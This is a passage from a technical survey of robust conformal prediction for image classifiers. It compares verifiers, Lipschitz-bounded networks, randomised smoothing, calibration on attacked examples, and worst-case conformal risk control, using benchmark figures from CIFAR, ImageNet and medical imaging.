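At radius 0.01, the calibration-side method's coverage was within about one percentage point of its target, with intervals 5% to 11% longer than the ordinary ones. At 0.04, the robust intervals were 22% to 75% longer. The attack used a single gradient step, so a stronger one might bring the measured coverage closer to 90%, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the attack. These are the best results for the verifier, and the network was very small.

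Verification took longer than smoothing in two of the three image tests. α-CROWN took about 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 7.2 seconds per CIFAR-100 image, while smoothing with 1,024 noisy copies took 0.09 seconds. Plain CROWN on TinyImageNet took about 0.2 seconds, slightly less than smoothing. Verifying 4,500 calibration images at 7.2 seconds each takes nine hours.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

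If the network's output has a known Lipschitz constant K in the input, a perturbation of length r moves the output by at most K·r for any image, so the defender needs no verifier. However, it is hard to find a K that is both valid and small. Computing the smallest valid constant for an existing network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid K, but it is usually far too large. For example, twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of about a million.

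*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* avoids the problem by training networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1 in the ℓ2 norm. The product is then also at most 1. The method is called lip-rcp, and its networks keep the constant down in several places:

- A weighted-sum layer has a constant equal to the most that it can stretch any vector. The training software adjusts free parameters and converts them into weights that are orthogonal or close to it. An orthogonal matrix preserves length exactly, so the layer meets the limit without shrinking differences between images.
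- The ImageNet network replaces ReLU with a function that sorts values in pairs. Sorting has a constant of 1 and, unlike ReLU, discards nothing.
- A residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, could raise the constant to 2. The network instead mixes the two in learned proportions that keep it at 1.
- The last layer gives each class output a constant of 1 separately.

After training, the user can export the network as ordinary weights, so it runs as fast as an unconstrained one of the same design. The training loss also rewards wide margins between classes, because with K fixed at 1, a label is safe only if its output is well above the cut-off.

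The score is s(x, y) = 1 − σ((f_y(x) − b)/T), where f_y is the network's output for label y, b and T are constants that the user chooses, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Its slope is never more than 1/4, so the score changes by at most

M = K·r/(4T).

With K = 1, r = 0.03 and T = 0.1, M is 0.075. Adding this to the threshold gives a robust region.

Shifting the output by K·r before computing the score gives a tighter bound than M with no extra computation. M assumes the steepest part of the curve, but most scores lie on flatter parts. If the output is 0.3 below b, for example, raising it by 0.03 lowers the score by only 0.016, from 0.953 to 0.937. With this shift, b and T no longer affect the region, because the score depends only on the label's own output. If the ordinary method accepts labels with an output of at least 0.40, the robust one accepts those with at least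 0.37.

This is also why lip-rcp doesn't use softmax. A softmax score depends on all the outputs, so its worst-case bound assumes that the label's own output moves up by K·r and all the others move down by K·r. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that Lipschitz bounds take very little computation but are pessimistic, because there may be no permitted input that produces that combination of outputs. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03, with a 1-Lipschitz network of 25 million parameters, prediction sets averaged 1.72 labels with the S-shaped score and 2.38 with softmax.

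The constant also limits the effect of poisoned calibration images. If an attacker alters k of them, each altered image's score moves by at most M, so the threshold falls by at most M and never below the score k places further down the sorted list. With 50 of 4,750 calibration images altered by up to 0.25, correcting for this possible drop increased the average CIFAR-10 prediction region from 2.07 labels to 2.19.

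### Comparisons with smoothing

In the main benchmark, lip-rcp produced smaller regions than the verifier and the smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet at the same small radii. But each method used its own network, and the verifier's was the small one described above, so the differences in region size reflect the quality of both the bounds and the networks.

Two CIFAR-10 comparisons at radius 0.03 hold the network fixed:

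| Network | Method | Average labels | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unconstrained | Verifier, test side | 4.45 | 98.6% |
| Small, unconstrained | RSCP+ with PTT, 1,024 copies | 8.36 | 98.3% |
| 1-Lipschitz, 10.7 million parameters | lip-rcp | 1.89 | 92.8% |
| 1-Lipschitz, 10.7 million parameters | CAS, 1,024 copies | 2.30 | 94.6% |

lip-rcp took 10 seconds per run on the 1-Lipschitz network and CAS took 2,615. CROWN ran out of memory, so there is no figure for a verifier on that network. Both comparisons put smoothing at a disadvantage, since neither network was trained on noisy images and the noise level was simply twice the radius. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* itself acknowledges that tuning the noise might improve CAS. BinCP, which gives smaller regions than either smoothing method in the table, is missing from both.

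The ImageNet comparison is less informative. At radius 0.02, lip-rcp averaged 111 labels out of 1,000 with 97.4% coverage and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds. CAS ran on a different network, and on only 500 images because of its running time, though lip-rcp averaged a similar 118.5 labels when it was also limited to 500 images.

A trivial region is easy to beat, and newer smoothing methods produce much smaller ones. RCP1's regions averaged 14.0 ImageNet labels at radius 0.06, a range that includes every perturbation of length 0.02. RCP1 has a weaker guarantee, but BinCP reaches similar sizes with a stronger guarantee, so the weaker guarantee can't explain the whole difference from lip-rcp. Some of the difference may come from the networks, which again aren't the same.

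Zargarbashi and colleagues also compared RCP1 with both deterministic methods on CIFAR-10 at small radii, and RCP1 gave smaller regions at 90% and 95% coverage. They used a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy for RCP1 and took the other methods' figures from the original papers. The verifier's network was 76.5% accurate. The comparison therefore shows that smoothing can use a much more accurate network, but not which method gives tighter bounds on the same network.

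### What each route costs

Both routes need the network's weights, so neither works for a model that the defender can only query. A verifier can at least handle a network that somebody else trained, if it supports the network's layers. The main obstacle is network size. Complete verification takes too long on a large network, and the bounds from incomplete methods grow looser with every layer until the regions are useless. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, would tighten the bounds, but *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* didn't use it because the radius may be unknown at training time. The conformal method works with any verifier, so a better verifier would improve it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's yearly contest, which ranks tools by scalability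 and speed on common hardware.

A Lipschitz network scales better but has to be trained with constraints that limit its Lipschitz constant. In small tests, these constraints added between 10% and 20% to training time, and less with larger batches. Ordinary transformers are ruled out because standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. The known constant is for the ℓ2 norm, so covering an ℓ∞ ball requires the same large increase in radius as with Gaussian smoothing.

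Accuracy can also be lower, because a network whose output changes slowly as its input changes has difficulty separating similar images of different classes. One of the 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 networks had a validation accuracy of 72.6%, while the VGG-19 network that Gendler and colleagues attacked reached 93.1% on clean images. Certified accuracy is the share of images on which the top guess is correct and provably stable. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 35.0% for a deterministic method that runs the network once and 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 runs, but they warn that the architectures differ.

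That gap may be closing. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters and improved on the certified ImageNet accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at radius 1, which is fifty times the radius used to test lip-rcp on ImageNet. They report certified accuracy rather than region size, but lip-rcp could use such a network without changing its calibration.

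## Calibrating on attacked examples instead of certified bounds

Certified bounds cover every permitted perturbation, but the regions are often too large to use when the attack is strong. An alternative that takes less computation is to attack each calibration input, set the threshold from the attacked scores, and use that threshold for all test inputs. This works for any network that the defender can attack and adds no computation at test time, but the guarantee covers only the attack used in calibration.

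### What the procedure guarantees

Let A(x, y) be the perturbed input that an attack produces from input x with true label y. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the defender scores each A(x, y) with its true label and takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold q. The region again contains every label with a score of at most q.

The ordinary coverage proof applies to the attacked examples. The attack is the same procedure each time, with a fresh random start if it uses one, so exchangeable clean examples give exchangeable attacked ones. Therefore

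P(Y ∈ C(A(X, Y))) ≥ 1 − α.

Coverage holds if the adversary applies attack A exactly as the defender did, with the same radius, step size and number of steps, and against the same network. The adversary is using a different attack if they read the threshold and keep restarting until the true label's score exceeds it. Coverage also holds against any other attack that never raises the true label's score above the score A would have reached on the same input.

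A stronger attack can break coverage because the score that an attack finds is only a lower limit on the worst score in the ball. Take the five calibration examples from before, with α = 1/3, and suppose an attack finds these scores:

| Calibration example | Score the attack finds | Highest score over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
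| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The fourth smallest found score gives a threshold of 0.48, while the exact worst cases would give 0.55. A test image's true label might score 0.46 under this attack and 0.52 under the worst perturbation. The region then contains the label if the adversary uses the defender's attack, but not if the adversary finds the worst perturbation. The defender can't tell from the found scores how far they are from the worst-case scores.

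An attack that is good at making the top guess wrong may be poor at raising scores. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) attacked both calibration and test images from CIFAR-100. With the same training method, the regions averaged 14.3 labels under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks for testing accuracy, and 23.8 under 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). This is probably because AutoAttack only needs to make the top guess wrong, whereas PGD keeps increasing the network's error. A threshold calibrated on AutoAttack images may therefore be too low for PGD images.

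### When the test attack has a different strength

Qian and Xing studied the case where the adversary uses the same attack as the defender but with a different radius. In their theory, for small perturbations, coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack, because a stronger one raises the threshold, and falls with the strength of the test attack, which raises the test score.

Suppose each extra 1/255 of attack strength raises the scores near the threshold by 0.01, and the density of true-label scores there is 0.7. Coverage then falls by about 0.7 percentage points for each 1/255 by which the test attack exceeds the calibration attack. If the user accepts coverage from 88% to 92%, the test strength can differ from the calibration strength by almost 3/255 in either direction. A stronger calibration attack shifts the range of acceptable test strengths upwards without changing its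 width.

The theory assumes that the network's probabilities are smooth, that the density of true-label probabilities is twice differentiable, and that the attack follows the gradient of the true label's probability. It also drops higher-order terms, so it predicts a direction but doesn't give a certified margin. The proofs use ℓ2 perturbations, while the experiments use ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 22/255, which may not be small enough for the approximation to hold.

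Qian and Xing tested a vision transformer and a ResNet on four image datasets. Their attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. They also used adversarial training at several strengths. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, with training at strength 4/255, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% in these ranges:

| Calibration strength | Test strengths with 88% to 92% coverage |
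|---|---|
| 8/255 | 6/255 to 11/255 |
| 16/255 | 14/255 to 20/255 |

The window moves roughly as the theory predicts. When test attacks had a strength of 10/255, calibrating with the stronger attack increased coverage from 89.4% to 93.7% and region size from 4.38 to 5.31 labels.

Other training strengths gave very different results. These are for the same transformer and dataset with calibration at 8/255:

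| Training strength | Coverage at 2/255 | Coverage at 8/255 | Coverage at 14/255 | Average labels at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

When calibration and test strengths match, coverage is close to 90% in every row, as exchangeability requires. But in the last two rows, coverage drops under the *weaker* test attack. Raising the calibration strength can also lower coverage. With training at 12/255 and a test attack of 10/255, calibrating at 16/255 instead of 8/255 lowered it from 91.2% to 88.8%. Both results contradict the monotone pattern that Qian and Xing report. The networks have probably learned to resist the particular step that FGSM takes at the strengths used in training.

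The row for 12/255 also shows how misleading a found attack can be. Every perturbation of size 2/255 is permitted at 14/255, so an adversary with the larger budget could use the smaller perturbations and reduce coverage to 71% or lower, although measured coverage at 14/255 is 92%. The prediction sets are small, averaging 1.11 labels, because the threshold is far too low for other perturbations in the same ball.

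### Preparing for a list of attacks

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can calibrate against several. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, compute a threshold for each attack on a list and use the highest. Their list has five entries:

- FGSM
- PGD
- SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries and so needs no access to the weights
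- the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- no attack.

The highest threshold is at least as high as the threshold for whichever of these attacks the adversary uses, so coverage is at least 1 − α.

The proof assumes that the adversary uses the same attack on every image. If each of the five attacks on the list causes misses on a different 10% of images, an adversary who picks the right one for each image causes misses on 50%. The defender can prevent this by taking the highest of the five scores for each calibration image and setting the threshold at the usual quantile of those maxima. The coverage guarantee then holds even if the adversary chooses a different attack from the list for each image.

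Luo and colleagues also treat the choice of network as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender picks a network, the adversary picks an attack, and the payoff to the adversary is the average number of labels per region. The figures below come from their tests on OrganAMNIST, a set of abdominal CT images in eleven classes, with the highest threshold for each network:

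| Network trained on | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | CW | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM images | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| PGD images | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| SPSA images | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.34 |
| Clean images | 9.58 | 8.93 | 9.46 | 9.34 | 5.01 |

With these numbers, the defender should choose the network trained on FGSM images and the adversary should choose PGD. Neither can do better by switching alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. In other games the equilibrium is a mixture, where the defender picks a network at random with fixed probabilities, but Luo and colleagues often found equilibria in which the defender uses a single network.

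The equilibrium holds only for these networks and the listed attacks. A new attack adds a column, which could change the best network and break coverage. The adversary in the game also computes perturbations against the network trained on clean images, whereas a real adversary with access to the deployed network would attack that one.

The last row shows how not knowing the attack affects the size of the prediction sets. The network trained on clean images averaged 5.01 labels, compared with 1.27 when the defender knew that the images were clean. The network trained on PGD images averaged 1.24 labels in both cases.

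Some measured coverages contradict the theorem. In one variant, which scores several perturbed copies of each image, coverage on clean images was only 79.5% for the network trained on PGD images. It should have been at least 90% because the list of attacks includes "no attack", and the gap is too large to be sampling error. That run must have violated one of the theorem's conditions.

### Covering most random perturbations

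For the weaker guarantee that averages over random perturbations, Ghosh and colleagues introduced adaptive probabilistically robust conformal prediction (aPRCP) in 2023.

The method takes a quantile of quantiles. The user picks a number s between 0 and α, which sets how to divide the permitted misses between examples and perturbations. With α = 0.1, s = 0.05 and 99 calibration examples, the steps are:

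1. Draw, say, 100 random perturbations of each calibration input and score them with the true label.
2. For each example, take the inner quantile at level (1 − α)/(1 − α + s) = 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. This is the 96th smallest of its 100 scores.
3. Take the outer quantile of these 99 values at level 1 − α + s = 0.95. This is the 95th smallest, and it becomes the threshold.

With probability 0.95, a new example has an inner quantile no higher than the threshold. At least 94.7% of its perturbations then leave the true label in the region. Multiplying the two levels gives 0.90. This calculation assumes the inner quantiles are exact, but an estimate from m perturbations has an error of roughly 1/√m. At s = 0, the inner level is 1, so the method must cover every perturbation.

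The defender can reach the same average coverage more simply by adding one random perturbation to each calibration input and then calibrating as usual, because the perturbed examples are exchangeable. Unlike this method, aPRCP also controls how the misses are distributed. In the example, its prediction sets contain the true label under nearly all perturbations for about 95% of inputs.

If the test perturbations come from a different distribution whose probabilities differ by at most d, the user can restore the guarantee by raising the inner level by d. In the example, this works for d up to about 0.05.

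Ghosh and colleagues compared aPRCP with RSCP, the original smoothing method, on 128 random perturbations of each test image. The ℓ2 radius was 0.125 for CIFAR-100 and 0.25 for ImageNet. With the cumulative score, RSCP's regions averaged about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet, and aPRCP's were about 20 labels smaller on each. aPRCP's regions are smaller mostly because its goal is weaker, since RSCP is designed to cover every perturbation in the ball.

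A second version of aPRCP calibrates on examples perturbed by gradient attacks instead of random perturbations, so it has no guarantee against a stronger attack. Under attack, its coverage was within about two percentage points of the 90% target, while RSCP covered over 95%. aPRCP's regions were more than ten labels smaller than RSCP's on both datasets.

### Training the network for smaller regions

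Calibrating on attacked examples restores coverage, but the regions may still be too large to be useful. Liu and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a common strength for testing adversarial attacks. For networks trained only on clean images, the regions under attack contained nearly every label on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, compared with averages of 1.03 and 2.39 labels on clean images. For adversarially trained networks, the regions averaged 2.54 and 14.29 labels under AutoAttack.

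Better accuracy under attack doesn't always give smaller regions. Liu and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with two refinements, TRADES and MART, on four datasets. On every dataset, MART improved accuracy under attack but also gave larger regions. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 27.4% while the average region grew from 14.29 to 15.26 labels. TRADES did better than their summary suggests, with smaller regions on three datasets and larger ones only on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs.

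Accuracy depends only on whether the true label ranks first, but region size also depends on how low the label ranks when it isn't first. Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty to adversarial training on the entropy of the network's probabilities, which pushes the network to concentrate probability on fewer labels. They also gave extra weight to images whose true label ranks just below first. Images that the network already classifies correctly, or whose true label ranks far down, get little or no extra weight.

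The extra weights reduced the average region from 14.29 to 11.61 labels on CIFAR-100 and from 23.73 to 18.54 on Caltech-256, which has 257 classes. The entropy penalty reduced the average region on CUB200 from 17.75 to 16.47 labels. Top-1 accuracy fell, and a small part of the reduction in region size comes from lower coverage, which went from 92.0% to 91.2% on CIFAR-100.

An adversary can also aim directly at region size. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, developed such an attack, called OPSA. It searches for the perturbation that maximises a smooth count of the labels whose outputs reach or exceed the true label's output:

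Σ σ((f_k(x̃) − f_y(x̃))/T), summed over all labels k.

Here f_k is the network's output for label k, σ is the S-shaped function from before, and T sets how sharply the count changes. The adversary doesn't need to know the threshold or the target coverage, because the true label's output is the cut-off.

The matching defence, OPSA-AT, trains the network on OPSA images. It splits each training batch in two, uses one part to compute a threshold, and attacks the other. It then updates the network to keep true labels above the cut-off and other labels below it. Average region sizes on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 were:

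| Attack | PGD training | TRADES | MART | OPSA-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.93 | 8.81 | 8.65 | 8.41 |
| FGSM | 38.01 | 28.27 | 29.17 | 24.52 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 38.22 | 32.05 | 35.17 | 33.85 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 38.22 | 32.04 | 35.14 | 33.74 |
| BETA (targets the easiest wrong label) | 32.98 | 20.38 | 20.40 | 17.00 |
| Square (uses queries only) | 33.03 | 11.61 | 11.60 | 13.81 |
| APGD (PGD with automatic step sizes) | 33.06 | 13.54 | 13.48 | 16.01 |
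| AutoAttack | 33.06 | 13.70 | 13.58 | 13.42 |
| OPSA | 39.23 | 32.30 | 35.38 | 32.07 |

OPSA-AT had the smallest regions under four of the eight attacks. TRADES had smaller regions under PGD, and MART had smaller ones under Square and APGD. The OPSA attack produced the largest regions for every network in the table except the one trained against it, but they were larger than PGD's by less than three labels, and often by less than one.

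Coverage was between 88% and 92% in every row because Bao and colleagues recalibrated for each one, attacking the calibration and test images in the same way. The table therefore shows how large the regions are when the defender knows the attack, but not whether a threshold set for one attack still works against another.

### Choosing between attacked and certified calibration

Calibrating on attacked examples is useful mainly because it gives usable regions at radii where certified methods struggle. On CIFAR-10, smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. BinCP's regions already averaged 3.48 labels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.50, and the verifier's ℓ∞ test used a radius of only 0.001. At 8/255, regions from Liu and colleagues' networks averaged about 2.5 labels under AutoAttack. The method also suits large networks, because the defender only has to attack the calibration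 set and run the network once on each test input.

The disadvantage is that nothing stops an adversary from using a different attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the attack is known.

This assumption is reasonable if the perturbation comes from a fixed process that doesn't react to the defence, such as a compression step or a fault that the defender can simulate. Calibrating on perturbed examples then gives the guarantee the user needs, and a certified bound would only make the regions larger. If an attacker can study the system and benefits when a region misses the true value, a certified method is the better choice, provided its regions are small enough to use. If they aren't, calibrating on attacked examples is still better than calibrating on clean ones, but the user should report the coverage as a measurement under named attacks and expect a stronger attack to reduce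 it.

A defender can also compute both the attacked and certified thresholds from the same calibration set. For each example, the score found by the attack is at most the true worst-case score, which is at most the certified upper bound. The attacked, exact and certified thresholds therefore follow the same order. If the attacked threshold is 0.70 and the certified one is 0.74, certification raises the threshold only slightly and is worth having. If they are 0.70 and 1.00, the exact threshold could be anywhere in between, and the defender needs a stronger attack or a tighter bound to narrow the range.

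## Bounding the worst-case loss instead of the miss rate

A miss rate counts all misses equally. This is too crude for a segmentation model, which marks the pixels of a medical image that belong to a tumour. If the marked area has to contain the whole tumour, leaving out 2% of it counts the same as leaving out all of it. The share of the tumour's pixels that the model leaves out is a more useful measure. This share is a loss between 0 and 1, and calibration can limit any loss with a known maximum, even under attack.

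*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses a parameter λ to set how cautious the system is. In the paper's segmentation example, the system marks every pixel with a tumour probability of at least 1 − λ. Raising λ enlarges the marked area, so the share of tumour pixels it misses cannot rise.

Let L(x, y; λ) be the loss on input x with true answer y. The worst-case loss of an example is its largest loss over the perturbation set:

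W(x, y; λ) = max over x̃ ∈ B(x) of L(x̃, y; λ).

If the system misses 4% of a tumour on the clean image and 30% under the most harmful permitted perturbation, the worst-case loss W is 0.30. If the loss is 1 when the region misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, W is 1 exactly when some permitted perturbation causes a miss, so keeping the average of W at or below α gives robust coverage.

### A loss that most examples stay below

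To find out how bad the loss can get for most patients, a user can treat the worst-case losses as scores. Fix λ before looking at the calibration data, compute W for each of 99 calibration examples, and take the 90th smallest value as the threshold t. Because W is a fixed function of the example, the rank argument for ordinary scores applies unchanged. With k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before,

P(W(X, Y; λ) ≤ t) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

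If t is 0.25, the user can expect that for about nine patients in ten, no permitted perturbation makes the system miss more than a quarter of the tumour. This doesn't require monotonicity, because the user tunes only t.

More often the user knows the tolerable loss t and wants to find λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this by replacing the original loss with one that is 1 when the original exceeds t and 0 otherwise. Applied to W with t = 0.2, their rule picks the smallest λ at which at most 9 of the 99 calibration examples have a worst-case loss above 0.2. The rule requires monotonicity, meaning that raising λ must never push an example's worst-case loss from below t to above it.

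### The expected loss

The quantile bound doesn't limit the loss of the remaining 10% of patients. With t = 0.25, the average worst-case loss could still be as high as 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325. Conformal risk control limits the average directly. For a loss with maximum 1, it picks the smallest λ that satisfies

(W₁(λ) + … + Wₙ(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Wᵢ(λ) is the worst-case loss of calibration example i. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses may sum to at most 9. If they sum to 14.2 at λ = 0.6, 9.6 at λ = 0.7 and 8.7 at λ = 0.8, the user needs the last of these three settings.

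The proof that the expected worst-case loss of a new example is at most 0.1 compares this rule with one that also uses the test example's losses.

1. Let λ′ be the smallest λ at which the average worst-case loss over all 100 examples is at most 0.1.
2. The real rule assumes that the test example has the maximum loss of 1, so it never picks a λ smaller than λ′.
3. Since no example's loss increases with λ, the test loss at the chosen λ is at most the test loss at λ′.
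4. The value of λ′ depends on the 100 examples only as a group, and the test example is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average, which is at most 0.1.

Step 3 requires each loss to be non-increasing and right-continuous in λ, and to be at most α at the most cautious setting. If the ordinary loss is non-increasing and right-continuous at every input, the worst-case loss is too, so the adversary adds no new condition on the shape of the loss. With a 0/1 loss, "sum at most 9" means at most 9 misses, which makes the 90th smallest score the threshold, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

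Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on unattacked images of gut polyps from five datasets, with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. With a target of 0.1, the missed share over 1,000 random splits averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114.

An expected loss of 0.1 can mean missing 10% of every tumour or missing one tumour in ten completely. A user who cares about the difference also needs the quantile bound.

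### The expected loss for one calibration set

Conformal risk control averages over calibration sets, so one user's expected loss can exceed 0.1. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, instead guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw, the expected loss with that particular set is at most α. Their simplest rule uses Hoeffding's inequality and picks the smallest λ at which the mean calibration loss is below

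α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This is the level ᾱ from the calibration-conditional coverage guarantee. With α = δ = 0.1, it is about 0.066 for n = 1,000. For n = 99 it is again negative, so no λ qualifies.

The proof uses monotonicity differently. Let λ* be the setting at which the true expected loss equals α. If the chosen λ has an expected loss above α, it must be smaller than λ*. The rule then also accepted λ*, so the calibration estimate of the loss at that one setting must have been too low by more than the margin. This happens with probability at most δ. The expected loss must be non-increasing in λ, but individual losses need not be. The proof also requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution.

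Bates and colleagues include the simple Hoeffding rule only as an illustration and recommend tighter ones. With the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality in their paper, 99 examples are already enough if the mean loss is at most about 0.042. For n = 1,000, the sharper form raises the permitted mean loss from 0.066 to 0.080.

These are the requirements for α = 0.1, applied to worst-case losses:

| Guarantee | n = 99 | n = 1,000 | What must not increase with λ |
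|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss at most t, with probability 90% | At most 9 examples above t | At most 99 examples above t | Whether an example's worst-case loss exceeds t |
| Expected worst-case loss at most 0.1, averaged over calibration sets | Mean at most 0.091 | Mean at most 0.099 | Each example's worst-case loss |
| Expected worst-case loss at most 0.1, for 90% of calibration sets (simple Hoeffding rule) | Impossible | Mean below 0.066 | The expected worst-case loss |

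### When more caution can raise the loss

Some useful losses aren't monotone. For example, the share of the marked area that is healthy tissue can rise or fall as the area grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses, conformal risk control can have an expected loss close to the maximum, whatever the target. Suppose each example's loss at each setting is 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, independently across examples and settings. With enough settings, one will have a loss of 0 on nearly all calibration examples by luck. The rule may pick that setting, but the expected loss on a new example is still 0.99.

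One fix is to replace each loss with the largest loss at λ or any higher setting. This maximum cannot increase as λ grows, so the guarantee holds again, but the chosen λ may be far too conservative unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the proof relies on stability, meaning that adding or removing one example hardly changes the losses at the chosen setting, and that monotonicity is only one way to ensure this. If the examples are independent and the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is zero at the most cautious setting, the user can choose the smallest setting on a fixed grid whose mean calibration loss is at most α. With n calibration examples, the expected loss then exceeds α by at most order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. For a grid of 101 settings, the bound on this excess is 0.075 with 1,000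 examples and 0.025 with 10,000. To guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.1 with 1,000 examples, the user would therefore have to set α to 0.025.

The excess is much smaller for smooth losses. Suppose the loss changes by at most 2 per unit of λ, and the mean loss stays well above α until it falls through α at a rate of at least 1 per unit of λ. With 1,000 examples, the excess is then at most about 0.002. The result also covers worst-case losses whose mean crosses α in this way, because a maximum of functions with the same Lipschitz constant in λ also has that constant.

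### Computing the worst-case loss is a certification problem

All of these rules assume W is known, but finding it requires searching every permitted perturbation of every calibration input. As with scores, an attack gives only a lower bound on W, so a guarantee requires a certified upper bound.

For segmentation, a verifier could compute the lowest probability that each tumour pixel can have over the ball. The share of tumour pixels whose lowest probability is below 1 − λ is then an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and each image needs only one verification for all values of λ. The bound may be loose, because a single perturbation may not be able to bring every tumour pixel to its lowest probability at once. Verifiers also scale poorly to large networks. Randomised smoothing can bound the loss for any network but needs many noisy copies of each calibration image.

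In 2025 Zargarbashi and colleagues avoided this computation by extending their single-copy smoothing method from coverage to other bounded losses. For a loss between 0 and 1, the steps are:

1. Replace α by the stricter level Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), where r is the ℓ2 radius and σ the noise level. For α = 0.1 and r/σ = 0.5, this is 0.037.
2. Add one draw of Gaussian noise to each calibration input and compute its ordinary loss, with no search for a worst case.
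3. Apply conformal risk control at the stricter level. With n = 99, the losses may now sum to at most 2.7 instead of 9.
4. Add fresh noise to the received input and use the chosen λ.

The proof mirrors the one for coverage. If v is the expected loss of one clean test example over its noise, no permitted perturbation can raise it above Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + r/σ). This function is concave in v, so differences between examples again can only help the defender, and the expected loss under attack is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.037) + 0.5) = 0.1. (The paper calls the loss non-decreasing in λ, but its rule needs a non-increasing one.)

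The method doesn't need the worst-case loss because it bounds a smaller quantity, the highest average loss over the noise that any allowed perturbation can cause. As with coverage, the bound holds only if the adversary chooses the perturbation before the system draws the noise.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The system marks every pixel where a chosen kind of object might be, and the loss is the share of the object's pixels outside the marked area. They used 100 calibration images, a target of 0.15, a radius of 0.06 and σ = 0.25, which makes the stricter level about 0.10. For cars, the average loss fell from 0.140 with ordinary risk control to 0.083 with the robust version. The marked area grew from 8.3% of the image to 11.0%, while cars occupy 5.4%. For pedestrians, who occupy 1.6% of the image, the marked area grew from 18.9%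 to 25.2%, and the robust version's average loss was 0.111.

Robustness enlarged the marked area by about a third in both cases. The loss for cars had a standard deviation of 0.20 across images, more than twice its mean, so the system must have missed a large part of the cars in some images.

### Replacing an expensive certificate with a calibrated proxy

Risk control can also limit the errors of a robustness check. A robustness certificate for a classifier approves an input only if no permitted perturbation can change the top label. Certifying one image with randomised smoothing typically takes about 2,000 runs of the network. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a proxy. The proxy adds noise to the input once and approves the input if the model's score for the predicted label exceeds a threshold λ.

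The proxy sometimes approves an input whose label the adversary has changed. This false approval is the loss, and the method limits its rate to α. The calibration images need no labels:

1. Run the full certificate once on each clean calibration image. If it approves the image, no permitted perturbation can change the label, so a false approval is impossible and the loss is 0.
2. For every other image, count a loss of 1 if the proxy approves a noisy copy. This is pessimistic, because an image without a certificate may still be safe.
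3. Choose the smallest λ that satisfies the risk-control rule at the stricter level. For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, that level is 2.7%.

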